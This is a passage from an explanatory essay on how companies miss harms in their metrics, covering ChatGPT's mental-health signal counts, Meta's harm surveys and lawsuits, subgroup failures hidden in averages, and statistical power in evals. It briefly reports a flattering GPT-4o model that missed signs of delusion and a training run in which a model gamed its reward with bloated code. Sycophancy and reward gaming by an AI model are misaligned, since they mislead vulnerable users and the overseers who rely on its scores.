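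Even most heavy users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. In the trial, participants were on average less lonely after four weeks but socialised less. Those who spent the most time with ChatGPT socialised less than the others and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use.

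The trial can't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. The researchers randomised the type of chat but not the time people spent on it, so lonely people may have chosen to use the chatbot more. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it, and about six in ten recruits dropped out or didn't meet the conditions for completion.

The classifiers matter more than the trial for the coverage gap, because they show that by the end of 2024 OpenAI could count emotional signs in millions of conversations without having anyone read them. A weekly chart of distress was therefore technically feasible. The study covered only conversations in English, and none of its questions were about delusions or mania, so the company would have had to write new ones. Writing such a question is quick, but it takes longer to check that the classifier finds real cases and little else,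 particularly when the cases are rare.

The findings appeared online in March 2025, the same month as the strange emails. The study led to the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team for this, and that, according to three employees, some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not introduce the reminders until August 4, when it published *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). In it, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare, although it was still developing tools to detect distress and had not yet published any count.

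### What OpenAI's counts measure

OpenAI published the first figures in October 2025, from an analysis it made after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. It gave them as percentages, which can be converted to numbers of people because ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
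| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows doesn't give the total number of people. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

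Rare conditions are hard to count because even a small error rate among healthy people produces many false alarms. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everyone else will flag 180 real cases and about 500 false ones. The total is 0.07% of users, more than three times the true rate of 0.02%. A detector can also underestimate the rate. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, it would flag 0.07% of users when the true rate was 0.14%. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially, but gives no error rates for the detector.

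Even a perfect detector couldn't answer the most important question, which is how many people ChatGPT made worse. The counts cover people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom would be unwell without it. To find out how many it harmed, OpenAI would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different models. The counts also don't cover the spring of 2025, when the more flattering model was in use. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But that range describes people who might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict the 0.07% who show signs in a given week.

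The counts establish that the problem was large enough to chart. When Phang and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users. If the rate then was close to 0.07%, a random sample of a million users would have included about 700 flagged people each week, enough for a team to notice if the number doubled.

Such a chart may not have changed anything. Until late 2024, the history fits a coverage gap well, probably because of how responsibilities were divided and because the problem was awkward to measure. After March 2025, the company had a published study, a set of alarming emails and a proposed remedy that required few resources, so a missing number explains less of the delay. By then the ChatGPT team was also watching how often users returned, and in April the company released an update that its own testers thought felt off. Competing priorities and honest doubts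 about the study could each plausibly explain the delay in those months. A weekly count might have resolved the doubts sooner, because it would have covered far more people than the 981 in the trial.

### Two ways of counting harm at Meta

Meta, by contrast, measured harm and published the figure. Its main measure is prevalence, the share of all content views that go to content that breaks its rules. In a complaint covered by Social Media Today, 33 American states compare this figure with Meta's own survey data. By the prevalence measure, only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech. In an internal survey called TRIPS (Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey), 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

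Arturo Béjar led work on user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and consulted for Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. He returned partly because his daughter, then 14, and her friends kept receiving sexual advances and abuse on Instagram. According to *Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025), he came to think that only a careful study would persuade managers who relied on data. The result was the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey.

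Meta (2024) describes the survey's design in an internal slide deck that is now a court exhibit. The researcher responsible wrote that TRIPS concentrated on experiences that broke the rules, but that people also had bad experiences on Instagram for other reasons. In June and July 2021, the team surveyed a random sample of users about 22 kinds of problem, from bullying and unwanted sexual advances to lost accounts. Each person answered questions about five randomly chosen problems and could say that each had occurred in the last seven days, earlier or never. Some respondents belonged to a holdout group without the latest well-being features, so the team could test whether those features helped. The team planned to repeat the survey and track progress every half-year, much as a dashboard would.

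Tsuji puts the number of responses at 270,000. Among users aged 13 to 15, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance in the previous week, 26% had seen discrimination and 11% had experienced bullying. An email that Béjar sent to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021 gave much higher early figures, 24.4% for unwanted advances and 21.8% for bullying, according to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023). The research team later revised the figure for advances to 13%. Because that figure nearly halved, it needs to be treated with caution, though one in eight children in a week is still a very high rate.

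The survey's best-known figure is the one Béjar gave the senators, that 51% of users had a negative experience on Instagram every week. This matches the deck's finding that 51.6% of respondents had encountered at least one problem. The figure is not a rate of serious harm, because the 22 problems included seeing too many advertisements, the app freezing, and too few people seeing one's posts. But the share who had encountered at least one of the 22 must have been higher, because each person answered about only five.

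Meta disputes Béjar's account of how it treated the survey. Its spokesman, Stone, told the *Wall Street Journal* for *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) that it was absurd to suggest a conflict between surveys and prevalence, and that the company acted on both. He also pointed out that the respondents came from all over the world and that the survey did not precisely define unwanted advances. The worldwide sample matters for claims specifically about American teenagers. The disagreement over the definition is one of principle, because Béjar thinks the person who received an advance should decide whether it was unwanted.

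### Why both numbers can be right

Prevalence is a share of views, while the surveys report a share of people. Someone who sees many posts has many chances to see a bad one. If a fraction p of views are of posts that break the rules, a person who sees n posts has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of seeing at least one, assuming that bad posts are spread evenly. With p at 0.001, or 10 in 10,000, a person who sees 214 posts in a week, about 30 a day, has a 19.3% chance, which matches the TRIPS figure for Instagram. At 1,000 posts the chance rises to 63%. Real exposure is less even, and people overlook some posts and judge others differently from Meta's reviewers, but the arithmetic shows that the two figures for hate speech needn't conflict.

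Béjar testified in court in August 2026 that Meta's public reports could understate the real risk by as much as 100 times, according to Lahiri (2026), in *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial*. Dividing a share of people by a share of views gives very large ratios, but such a ratio doesn't measure the error in either number. The fairer complaint is that parents want to know how likely their child is to encounter something harmful, and a share of views doesn't measure that.

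Definitions explain another part of the difference. Prevalence includes only content that breaks the rules, so even a perfectly accurate measure would leave out much of what upsets teenagers. Béjar told the Senate that before 2015 his team knew that well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases that teenagers rated as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. Fortune (2023) reported that sending vulgar sexual messages to children did not necessarily break Instagram's rules. Media Matters' *Former Meta security expert details how executives ignored warnings* gives the example of an adult who could fill the comments under a teenager's posts with kiss emojis without clearly violating any rule.

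Counting complaints would have missed most of the bad experiences. By Béjar's figures, 1% of the people who had a bad experience reported the content, and 2% of those people got it removed. Of a million users, then, 510,000 would have a bad experience in a given week and 5,100 would report it. A chart of successful reports would count only the 100 or so who got the content removed.

How many people complain depends partly on the form. When Béjar's earlier team offered teenagers a form about "bullying and harassment", 11% of the 13- and 14-year-olds who started it finished. After the team rewrote it in teenagers' own words and widened it to cover more problems, 82% did. The team changed several things at once, so the wording may not explain the whole increase, but the options on a form clearly affect which failures get recorded. When Béjar returned in 2019, he found that the tools for bullied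 teenagers were gone and that nobody on the new team knew about the earlier work, so the gap his team had closed had reopened within four years.

### What the court cases added

State lawyers have treated the difference between Meta's published and internal figures as evidence of deception. In *Utah v. Meta Unredacted Public Complaint* (2024), Utah alleges that Meta published favourable figures while secretly keeping a parallel set of data that showed shockingly high rates of harm. Tennessee alleges that Meta also restricted internal access to alarming findings. These are one side's accusations in litigation, although the survey deck confirms that the second set of data existed.

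Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told a New Mexico jury in February 2026 that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards. The jurors still found Meta liable for misleading consumers about risks to children. They ordered it to pay $375 million, and Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Lee's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* reports that the jurors' checklist of allegations included a failure to disclose what the company knew about how common content about teen suicide was. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address harm to young people.

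The case in which Béjar testified in August, brought by California and three other states, never reached a verdict because Meta settled with 52 attorneys general less than ten days after the trial began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to change its apps for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing. As a result, no court has ruled on the claim that the public reports understate risk a hundredfold.

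The settlement gives an independent auditor access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, to check whether the company carries out the agreed changes. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) mentions public summaries of the auditor's findings. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute expects the full reports to stay confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge the level of risk. Béjar wants someone outside the company to measure the harm young people actually experience.

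### Whether Meta's managers could see the harm

Béjar's testimony is mixed on whether Meta's managers noticed the harm, which is a separate question from whether Meta misled the public, the one a jury considers. He told the Senate that at Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". If so, the lack of an official metric hid the harm from managers. But he also says that executives knew. According to Béjar, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, could tell him from memory what percentage of users were having such experiences, and both Cox and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, were well aware of the scale.

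The claims are consistent if the missing number affected what managers did more than what they knew. Béjar told the Senate that metrics at Meta determine how many people work in a department and what employees are rewarded for. He told Tsuji that when his colleagues proposed goals based on the harm people experienced, the goals disappeared at executive review. According to the *Journal*, the survey also met resistance from managers who had built their careers on small improvements in prevalence. So Meta had measured users' experiences, but nobody had to improve the results.

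That makes preference a better explanation than ignorance, at least among top executives. Béjar testified that "mountains move in months" at Meta once Zuckerberg makes something a priority, according to Insurance Journal's *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta* (2026). He is a committed critic of Meta, and most of the evidence about what executives knew comes from him. Meta denies that it neglected the risks. Its *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) lists suicide prevention tools from 2017 and limits from 2021 on adults starting private chats, so the company did act on some of these harms.

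Meta's lawyers suggested another reason for slow progress, the difficulty of the problems. Michigan Public's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026) reports that under cross-examination Béjar agreed that his colleagues were capable and that none of the risks he had worked on had been solved. Difficulty may explain why bullying persists on a network of that size, but it is a poor explanation for a missing report button. As far as Béjar could find in September 2023, two years after his email to the executives, a teenager still could not flag a conversation on Instagram as an unwanted sexual advance.

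## Failures hidden inside averages

An accurate average can hide a failure concentrated in one group of users or one kind of request, as Claude's overall sycophancy rate did. The average includes the failure, unlike in a coverage gap, but the failure has too little weight to change it much.

### How an average stays good

If every case belongs to exactly one group, the overall error rate E is the sum of each group's share of the cases times that group's error rate:

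E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Here w is a group's share, e is its error rate, and the shares add up to 1.

Suppose customers ask an assistant 95% of their questions in English and 5% in Portuguese. The assistant gets 2% of the English questions wrong and 40% of the Portuguese ones. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. A manager who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that 40% of the Portuguese answers are wrong.

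The average can improve while the small group does worse. If a new version cuts the English error rate to 1% and raises the Portuguese rate to 55%, the overall rate falls to 3.7%. The new version would win an A/B test that compared only the overall rates.

A good average can hide a very high error rate in a small group. A group's error rate can be as high as the overall error rate divided by the group's share of cases. With an overall error rate of 3.9%, a group with 5% of the cases could have an error rate of 78%, and the system could fail on every case in a group with less than 3.9% of them.

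The obvious remedy is disaggregation, which means reporting the score separately for different groups, uses or conditions. Someone has to choose the groups, and the data must include which group each case belongs to.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how a company traced a minor fault in its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

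In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for them to be included in the investigation. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI seems to have counted these words only because the researcher asked.

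A word can become 175% more common and still be rare. If it appeared in one response in 10,000 before the rise, it would appear in fewer than three in 10,000 afterwards. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time, which was reasonable given the evidence it had, since one "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming.

The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. OpenAI analysed its traffic again and found that mentions of the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of the personality styles ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins.

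Dividing a group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate relative to the average. The rate is 66.7 / 2.5, or about 26.7 times the average, for Nerdy responses and 33.3 / 97.5, or about 0.34 times the average, for all others. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

OpenAI published no absolute rates, so this example uses an invented total. If a million responses contained 3,000 goblins, 2,000 of them would be in the 25,000 Nerdy responses, or one in every 12.5 responses. The other 1,000 would be spread over 975,000 responses, or one in every 975. Assuming that goblins appear independently and never twice in one response, Nerdy users would see at least one in 81% of 20-response conversations, and other users in 2%. Two users could therefore give very different but accurate accounts of how often goblins appear.

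This also makes the habit easy to miss in informal testing. In *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blogger who experimented with OpenAI's models for about an hour could not get them to mention goblins in simple one-question chats. The same post reports that the leaderboard company Arena had confirmed the trend from its own traffic, where it could count words across a large number of conversations.

### From the split to the cause

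The total number of goblin mentions had already shown a change, but many explanations fit it. People might have been talking about goblins more across the internet, or asking ChatGPT for more help with fantasy games. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT's personalities. Because the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, investigators could ask what was different about that setting.

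Nerdy differed in at least two ways. It had its own system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, which called for playful language. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The prompt alone could have produced some of the concentration, so the split narrowed the possible causes but did not identify the cause.

OpenAI used its coding agent Codex to compare responses that the model had written to the same task during training, with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had been unintentionally rewarding the model for mentioning goblins.

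This still did not explain why other users saw them. OpenAI therefore tracked the habit during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The reward applied only to Nerdy responses, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a learned behavior will stay in the setting where it was rewarded. Some of the model's responses then became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

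OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, and mentions of the creatures fell. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. Splitting the results by personality would no longer have isolated the problem, because the habit had spread beyond Nerdy. As a stopgap, OpenAI told Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, from The Decoder, reproduces the instruction.

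Splitting the goblin count by user setting earlier might have kept GPT-5.5 from picking up the habit. This would have required little more than the count OpenAI made in November and a record of each user's setting. But OpenAI gives no breakdown for November, so outsiders can't tell whether Nerdy already stood out. OpenAI could also reasonably have seen the number and decided that a few goblins didn't justify an investigation.

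An average can also hide failures during training, when it combines several qualities of one answer instead of several groups of users. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to write its own software tools. Early in training, programs with extra helper functions tended to earn high rewards, so the model wrote more of them. By the sixth step, its programs had become so elaborate that the name it declared for a tool no longer matched any function in the code. The overall reward showed little sign of this problem, but a separate count of mismatched names revealed it.

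### Faces, fractures and collapsed lungs

The best-known demonstration of a misleading average is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own, with pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on a standard six-point scale, and the researchers combined these into two groups, the three lighter types and the three darker ones.

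| Error rate | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Splitting the results by sex or skin type alone would have shown only part of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people, but this combined its best result, for darker-skinned men, with its worst, for darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for darker-skinned people, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

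The average also depends on who is in the test set. Darker women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians but only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark. If IBM's system had the same four error rates on IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error rate would be about 5% instead of 12.1%. A company could therefore report a much lower average error rate without improving the software for anyone.

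Differences in photo quality are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of comparable resolution and included many people of both skin groups. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and no one else. The researchers caution that skin colour may not be the only cause. Facial shape or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data may have contributed.

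None of the three companies reported results on existing benchmarks in its product documentation, so the audit can't show whether their teams knew about the gap or had ever looked for it.

Medical data may contain important subgroups that nobody has labeled, a problem that Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect several conditions, including collapsed lungs. A radiologist who reviewed the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

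The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the researchers computed the AUC for each group. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned partly to recognise the drain, which is much easier to see than the collapsed lung.

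The model did best on patients with drains, who made up 80% of the collapsed lung cases in the test set, and this kept the overall figure respectable. These patients needed the model least because they were already receiving treatment and were usually out of danger, whereas an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. An average weights each group by its size in the test set, which may have little to do with how much harm a mistake in that group would cause.

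A hip fracture detector in the same study had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.994 and missed 1.9% of fractures overall, but it missed 10% of the subtle ones. A model for detecting abnormalities in bone and joint X-rays did much worse on degenerative joint disease than on other abnormalities, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this gap unlikely to affect patients, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

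### Endlessly many groups

The main statistical objection to disaggregation is that data can be split in endless ways, and some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a model is equally reliable for every group, and a team tests each group for a difference using the usual 5% threshold. With m independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which is 64% for 20 groups and 99.4% for 100.

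The number of possible groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts about a conversation, such as whether it is long or includes code, define 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups, because each fact can be true, false or ignored. If every group were large enough to test, almost 3,000 of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

A team can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests a 5% threshold becomes 0.05%. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for medical AI, uses a slightly less strict version called Holm–Bonferroni. But it warns that comparing every pair of subgroups requires such a heavy correction that real differences may no longer count as significant. It also warns against choosing groups to test after seeing the results, which makes a chance difference look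 like a confirmed prediction.

Choosing the groups in advance avoids much of the trouble. Buolamwini and Gebru built their test set around four groups, and the gap they found was far too large to be due to chance. IBM's system misclassified about 94 of roughly 270 darker women, compared with the 33 or so expected from its overall error rate. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify relevant subsets of their test data, and notes that results on subsets are an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

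The goblin split would also remain statistically significant after almost any correction for multiple comparisons, even though OpenAI had not planned it. If there had been only three goblin mentions, scattered at random over all responses, the chance that at least two came from the 2.5% of responses that used the Nerdy personality would be about 0.2%. ChatGPT produced far more than three, so the chance that at least two-thirds of them came from Nerdy responses would be much smaller.

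But a list drawn up in advance can include only the groups that somebody thought of. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting results by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures tied to image features missing from clinical records. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have. The chest drain was one such case, and a person found it only by looking at the errors.

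### Checking on fresh data

A team can search freely for weak groups in one part of its data if it then checks whether the same groups do badly in a part it has not yet examined. A group that looked bad by chance will usually score closer to the average in the second part.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the errors that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, made on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. When they split the questions by each of 34 properties, 20 of the splits showed a gap in error rate of at least ten percentage points. Anyone browsing these splits on a dashboard would have had 20 apparent discoveries to investigate. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test, and it failed once the researchers corrected for having tested 34 properties. Its gap shrank from 36 points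 to 5 in fresh data.

The researchers also built a test in which they knew what made some questions harder. The model had to find a code in a set of linked tables, and some questions needed three lookups instead of one. It got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the one-lookup questions. Their procedure, JANUS, easily detected this pattern. JANUS measures the gap in error rates between questions that differ in some property and compares it with the gaps that appear after randomly shuffling the property's labels. It then uses new questions to check any gap that passes this comparison.

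This caution makes JANUS likely to miss moderate gaps when samples are small. In simulations with samples as small as the study's, it confirmed a real gap of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It reached a rate of about 80% only for gaps of around 36 points, or 46 in the set-up modelled on LongBench v2. Repantis and colleagues therefore say they can't rule out moderate differences on the public benchmarks, even though they confirmed no pattern there.

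Small groups are a common obstacle in medicine too. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares how well two kinds of prediction model perform in different groups of patients. Only 57 of 156 groups had enough data for an adequately powered test, and the largest gap appeared in a group whose estimate was highly uncertain. A team may miss a serious fault if it ignores such a group, but it will waste much of its time if it acts on every such gap. It seems better to collect more cases from the groups where a mistake would do the most harm.

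### Automatic searches for weak groups

People use language models for so many things that it is harder to choose groups in advance. Researchers have therefore built programs that search for groups on which a model performs poorly, a task known as slice discovery.

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each question in a benchmark requires. It groups similar skills and divides each group into narrower ones to build a tree that runs from a broad subject down to single questions. It then searches for branches where the tested model scores significantly below a chosen level. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometry.

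EvalTree does not correct for the many branches it tests, so some of the weak areas it finds could be due to chance. But Zeng and colleagues held back some questions when identifying the weak areas, and the models generally did badly on the held-back questions from those areas too. They also used the results to choose training data for another model. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as it did with training data aimed at mathematics in general.

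Models with the same average can have different weaknesses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares language models in pairs, word by word, on about 80 million words of text. It groups words that appear in similar contexts and keeps the groups that one model predicts clearly better than the other. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost the same perplexity (9.86 and 9.80), a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Even between models this closely matched, the program found differences, such as how well they predicted formatting and certain sentence structures. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the groups largely by reading them, so the results are more useful for suggesting what to test than for proving a weakness.

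More recent searches for failures cover several benchmarks or generate new questions. *FailureScope* (2026) sorts tasks from several benchmarks into 25 groups, largely according to which models fail them. To test whether the groups reflect more than chance, it shuffles each model's successes and failures 1,000 times, and the real pattern falls well outside the shuffled results. The groups still overlap a good deal, with a separation score of 0.119, where 1 is best and 0 means no clear boundary. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to expose errors, then clusters the errors. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, which the paper takes as a sign that they fail in more ways. This may be partly because a larger set of errors is easier to divide.

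Automatic search can also fail to separate the group that matters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple clustering method on their X-rays. It worked well for collapsed lungs, where only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. But it barely separated the known subgroups in the bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* suggests why such methods struggle. They usually group images by the model's internal representation, but training tends to make a model discard details that seem irrelevant to its task, and the failures may share one of those details.

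People can supply some of what the clustering lacks. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) explores asking a person whether selected examples belong to a suspected group, then using the answers to find other examples in that group. This still depends on someone recognising what a few errors have in common, as the radiologist did with the missing drains.

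## Failures too small to tell from noise

A team can track the right number for the right group of users and still miss a failure, because the number changes too little to stand out from its normal variation. This variation has two main sources. The tasks in an eval are a sample of everything people might ask the system to do, and another sample would have been a little easier or harder. The model's output is also partly random, so it may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next even though nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing eval results, points out that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the published scores of two competing models.

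### False alarms and missed alarms

A team watching a score needs a rule for deciding when a drop is big enough to investigate. The rule can flag a drop when the system is no worse (a false alarm) or flag nothing when the system is worse (a missed alarm). Statistical power is the probability that the rule will flag a real drop of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) notes that they often treat 80% power as the minimum.

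Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies these ideas to language models and considers how to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. Suppose an update lowers an assistant's true pass rate from about 70% to 67%, and the team tests each version on its own random set of 500 tasks. The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces. For the difference between two pass rates near p, with n tasks per version, it is:

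SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 500, the standard error is about 2.9 points. The usual 5% rule flags a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 5.7 points. A real drop of 3 points will produce a measured difference that large only about 18% of the time. About 15% of the time, the worse version will score higher.

The number of tasks each version needs for 80% power is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

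Here δ is the size of the drop, and 0.84 is the extra margin, in standard errors, that raises the chance of detection to 80%. For a 3-point drop, n is about 3,700. Because the formula squares δ, detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many tasks.

The team can do much better by giving both versions the same tasks. The difficulty of the tasks then affects both scores equally, and only the tasks on which the versions get different results help to tell them apart. If they disagree on a fraction d of the tasks, the formula becomes:

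n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, detecting the 3-point drop takes about 860 tasks. If they disagree on only 5%, it takes about 430, so the original 500 tasks would have been enough.

The standard method for such paired results is McNemar's test, which counts the disagreements, meaning tasks that only one version passes. If the update made no difference, each disagreement is as likely to favour the new version as the old one. With 860 tasks and 86 disagreements, a real 3-point drop would typically mean that the old version alone passes 56 tasks and the new version alone passes 30. By chance alone, a split at least that lopsided against the new version would occur less than 1% of the time.

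A team that only wants to know whether an update made things worse can use a one-sided version of the test, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends for models that engineers have optimised. This version needs about 680 tasks instead of 860. The paper also warns that a model that barely passes the threshold may still be slightly worse. "No significant drop" can mean that the model is fine or that the test had too few tasks to detect a drop.

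Repeating each task reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but ten attempts at each of 500 tasks give a less precise estimate than one attempt at each of 5,000. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and *evalci* reports that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Standard errors that small would raise a test's false alarm rate from the intended 5% to between 24% and 43%.

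False alarms also accumulate over time. A team that runs one eval a day and uses the 5% rule can expect about 18 false alarms a year. If it tightens the rule to 0.1%, it can expect one about every three years, but its chance of detecting the 3-point drop falls from 80% to 31%, even with 3,700 tasks per version. To reduce both false alarms and missed failures at once, the team needs more data or a measure that the failure affects more strongly.

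### Three server bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how they overlapped.

The first bug began on August 5, when some requests for the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

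About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Anthropic explains that the routing was "sticky", so later messages in a conversation were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. Customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud service were almost entirely unaffected.

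The second bug began on August 25, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers using Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or make obvious syntax errors in code. Engineers reversed the change on September 2.

The third bug involved a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes dropped the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until late August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

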